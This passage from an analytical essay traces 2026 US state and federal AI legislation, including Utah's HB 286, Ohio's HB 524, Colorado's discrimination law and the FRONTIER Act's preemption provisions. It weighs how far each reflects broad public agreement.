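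Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the heaviest duties fell on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The child protection plan covered chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. Developers would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

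On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its entire argument is one sentence, which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and it mentions no specific provision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the pressure on Fiefia, and Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reported that officials had told him no changes would make the bill acceptable.

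The administration's wider agenda does supply a reason, since it wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of separate state rules. Companies make the same argument. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a panel in December 2026 that state laws can conflict. His example was laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data that companies could use for them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a serious argument for federal standards, but it applies to almost any state AI bill and gives little evidence of whether people in Utah disagreed over this one.

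Many Utah Republicans did not share the administration's view. Governor Spencer Cox said that regulation should be left to the states, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Republican lawmakers from several states also wrote to protest against officials pressing their colleagues to abandon such bills, as Mintz reported in March. Fiefia's announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, claims that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill. That figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from the bill's sponsor, and the committee's unanimous vote does not show that the whole legislature agreed, but the available evidence points towards broad support.

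After the memo, the House put the bill on hold, and Fiefia withdrew it. (Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the Senate, but Utah News Dispatch reported that it stalled on the House floor.) In June he beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary for the state Senate, with 69.5% of the vote. The dispute with the White House evidently did not end his career, though the result does not show that voters chose him because of his position on AI.

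### Ohio and the committee chair

Ohio's HB 524 is closer to an AI behaviour norm. It would let the state investigate developers whose models generate content that encourages self-harm or violence, and fine them up to $50,000 per violation. Its two lead sponsors are Christine Cockley, a Democrat, and Ty Mathews, a Republican. The Ohio Senate's *House Bill 524 Committee Activity* lists the state's Catholic Conference and a suicide prevention foundation among the bill's supporters. Nobody had testified against the bill as of its third hearing, according to the Ohio House of Representatives website.

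The committee's Republican chair, Thad Claggett, nevertheless held it back. He told News 5 Cleveland that all eight AI bills before his committee raised problems for liberty or imposed unnecessary burdens, so none was ready. He wanted a law that would not need immediate amendment. On HB 524, he argued that developers were not the problem, because a bot's harmful output comes "generations down the line" from their work.

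Another Republican on the committee, Ron Ferguson, fully supported the bill in concept but had a narrower concern about how much evidence the attorney general would need to open an investigation without a complaint, according to the Ohio House of Representatives website. The sponsors said they were willing to change the wording.

These are reasonable concerns. A model may produce a harmful answer after another company has modified it, and "encouraging" self-harm could cover a novel about suicide. But a committee can address them by amending the bill before voting on it. Cockley blamed technology companies' political spending and legislators' fear of those companies, but she did not show that either had influenced Claggett.

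Ohio has wide agreement on the aim but may have real disagreement about the text, and nobody can tell without a vote or a poll on the text. In both states, somebody other than the voters stopped the process before it could measure support. This resembles the method Bachrach and Baratz described, except that these sponsors did get their grievances heard.

An outsider who saw only that Utah and Ohio had no such laws might wrongly conclude that their people could not agree. A legislature that adopted the consensus-only rule could guard against this by guaranteeing a floor vote to any bill whose full text passes the test of agreement. Committee chairs could still propose amendments but could not keep a widely supported norm from a vote. The guarantee would take power from party leaders, who would have to agree to it.

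### Where the parties do divide

Rules on algorithmic discrimination are a better example of a contested question. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring businesses to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Supporters saw it as an extension of civil rights law. Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled it out, suggesting that it could force models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

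Each side can call its position fair. Suppose accurate hiring software recommends 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. A supporter of the Colorado law might suspect that the software repeats past discrimination and ask the employer to investigate. A critic might say that adjusting the scores would itself be discrimination.

National politicians divide on the subject largely by party. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for civil rights legislation on AI (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trump's 2025 order on government purchases of AI treats diversity programmes as a threat to accuracy. The division is not perfectly partisan, since Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement for the law in May 2026. Officials' positions are also only indirect evidence about voters.

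The Colorado dispute also shows that policy on a contested question can change even when no side can win a national vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the original law, and that the state rewrote it before a court ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements.

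In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law. None of these steps required a vote in Congress or agreement between the parties.

### How the FRONTIER Act would limit the states

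Preemption by statute would be clearer, and Congress has moved towards it in stages. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have put a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models, but not on laws about using them. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state AI laws into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, also opposed it.

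In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), has no three-year limit, so its bar on state laws would last until Congress changed it. On catastrophic risk, Section 9 would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about what they disclose, who audits them, or which incidents they report. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

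The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. But the section spares general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and individuals who use AI, and states' own purchases. It also spares laws that protect minors from AI harms, including rules on sexual content, self-harm, age checks and parental controls. On a plain reading, it would sort some familiar rules as follows:

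| State rule | Would the July text bar it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HB 286's public safety plan | Yes | It requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk |
| HB 286's child protection plan | No | It protects minors |
| HB 524's fines for content encouraging self-harm | Probably not | It concerns output, not the three areas |
| A rule that chatbots must give an abortion clinic's address | Probably not | It concerns output, not the three areas |

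The act would therefore leave most AI behaviour norms to the states, including the most divisive ones. It would mainly bar state rules about developers' reporting. Anyone who supports federal preemption to stop majorities from imposing their views through chatbots would need a different bill.

By November, Trahan was revising the text. A summary she released on 19 November proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when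 AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

If a federal act sets only a floor, someone still has to compare it with state laws. Suppose the act gives developers a week to report any serious incident, while a state gives them one day but covers only fatal incidents. Because the state's rule is stricter on timing but narrower in scope, a judge or an agency would have to decide whether it was more protective overall, and companies would not know which rule to follow until then.

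### Why preemption differs from silence

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety by the end of 2026, which left California, New York and Illinois free to pass their own. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would take away much of that freedom but replace the state duties with federal ones. The 2025 moratorium would have restricted state laws without replacing them, but the Senate's version applied only to states that wanted money from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Trump's December order also put financial pressure on states, by denying certain broadband funds to those with "onerous" AI laws.

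Preemption also changes whose agreement counts. Suppose every main group in Utah supports a rule on companion chatbots, but Americans as a whole are divided over it. If Congress is silent, Utah can pass the rule with the support of the people it mainly affects, but it cannot if Congress preempts state laws. Someone who wants law to reflect broad agreement therefore has a reason to prefer that Congress stay silent, unless the state rule would affect people elsewhere.

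Companies answer that it often would, because they sell the same product everywhere. Schruers's association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions. The problem of conflicting rules is easier to establish than its cost. According to the same analysis, states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

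The fairest way to apply the consensus-only rule would be to hold preemption to the same threshold as any other AI law. Otherwise a bare majority in Congress could bar every state from regulating AI. The moratorium could not have met that threshold in July 2025. Floor preemption might, because it would take less power from the states, but only a vote on the finished text would settle the question.

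### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump remains president. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is a strong sign of interest, but it does not show which AI rules those voters want.

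The new Democratic majorities still need some Republican support to pass most bills. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats need four of the 44 Republicans, or about 9%. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the Senate, that would take 11 Republicans, or 25%, if every senator voted and the Democrats stayed together. These rules require far less Republican support than a consensus-only rule that requires 60% within each party.

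Some cooperation between the parties had begun by the end of November. Two Democrats and a Republican are to lead the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, before Trahan announced her changes. Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

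Lau and colleagues say states may move faster. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. If Ohio's HB 524 does not pass before the session ends in December, Cockley hopes it will do better next year under the Democratic governor-elect, Amy Acton. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah, where Republicans remain in charge.

Nobody at the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law soon. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would produce one. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect a president to sign one within a year.
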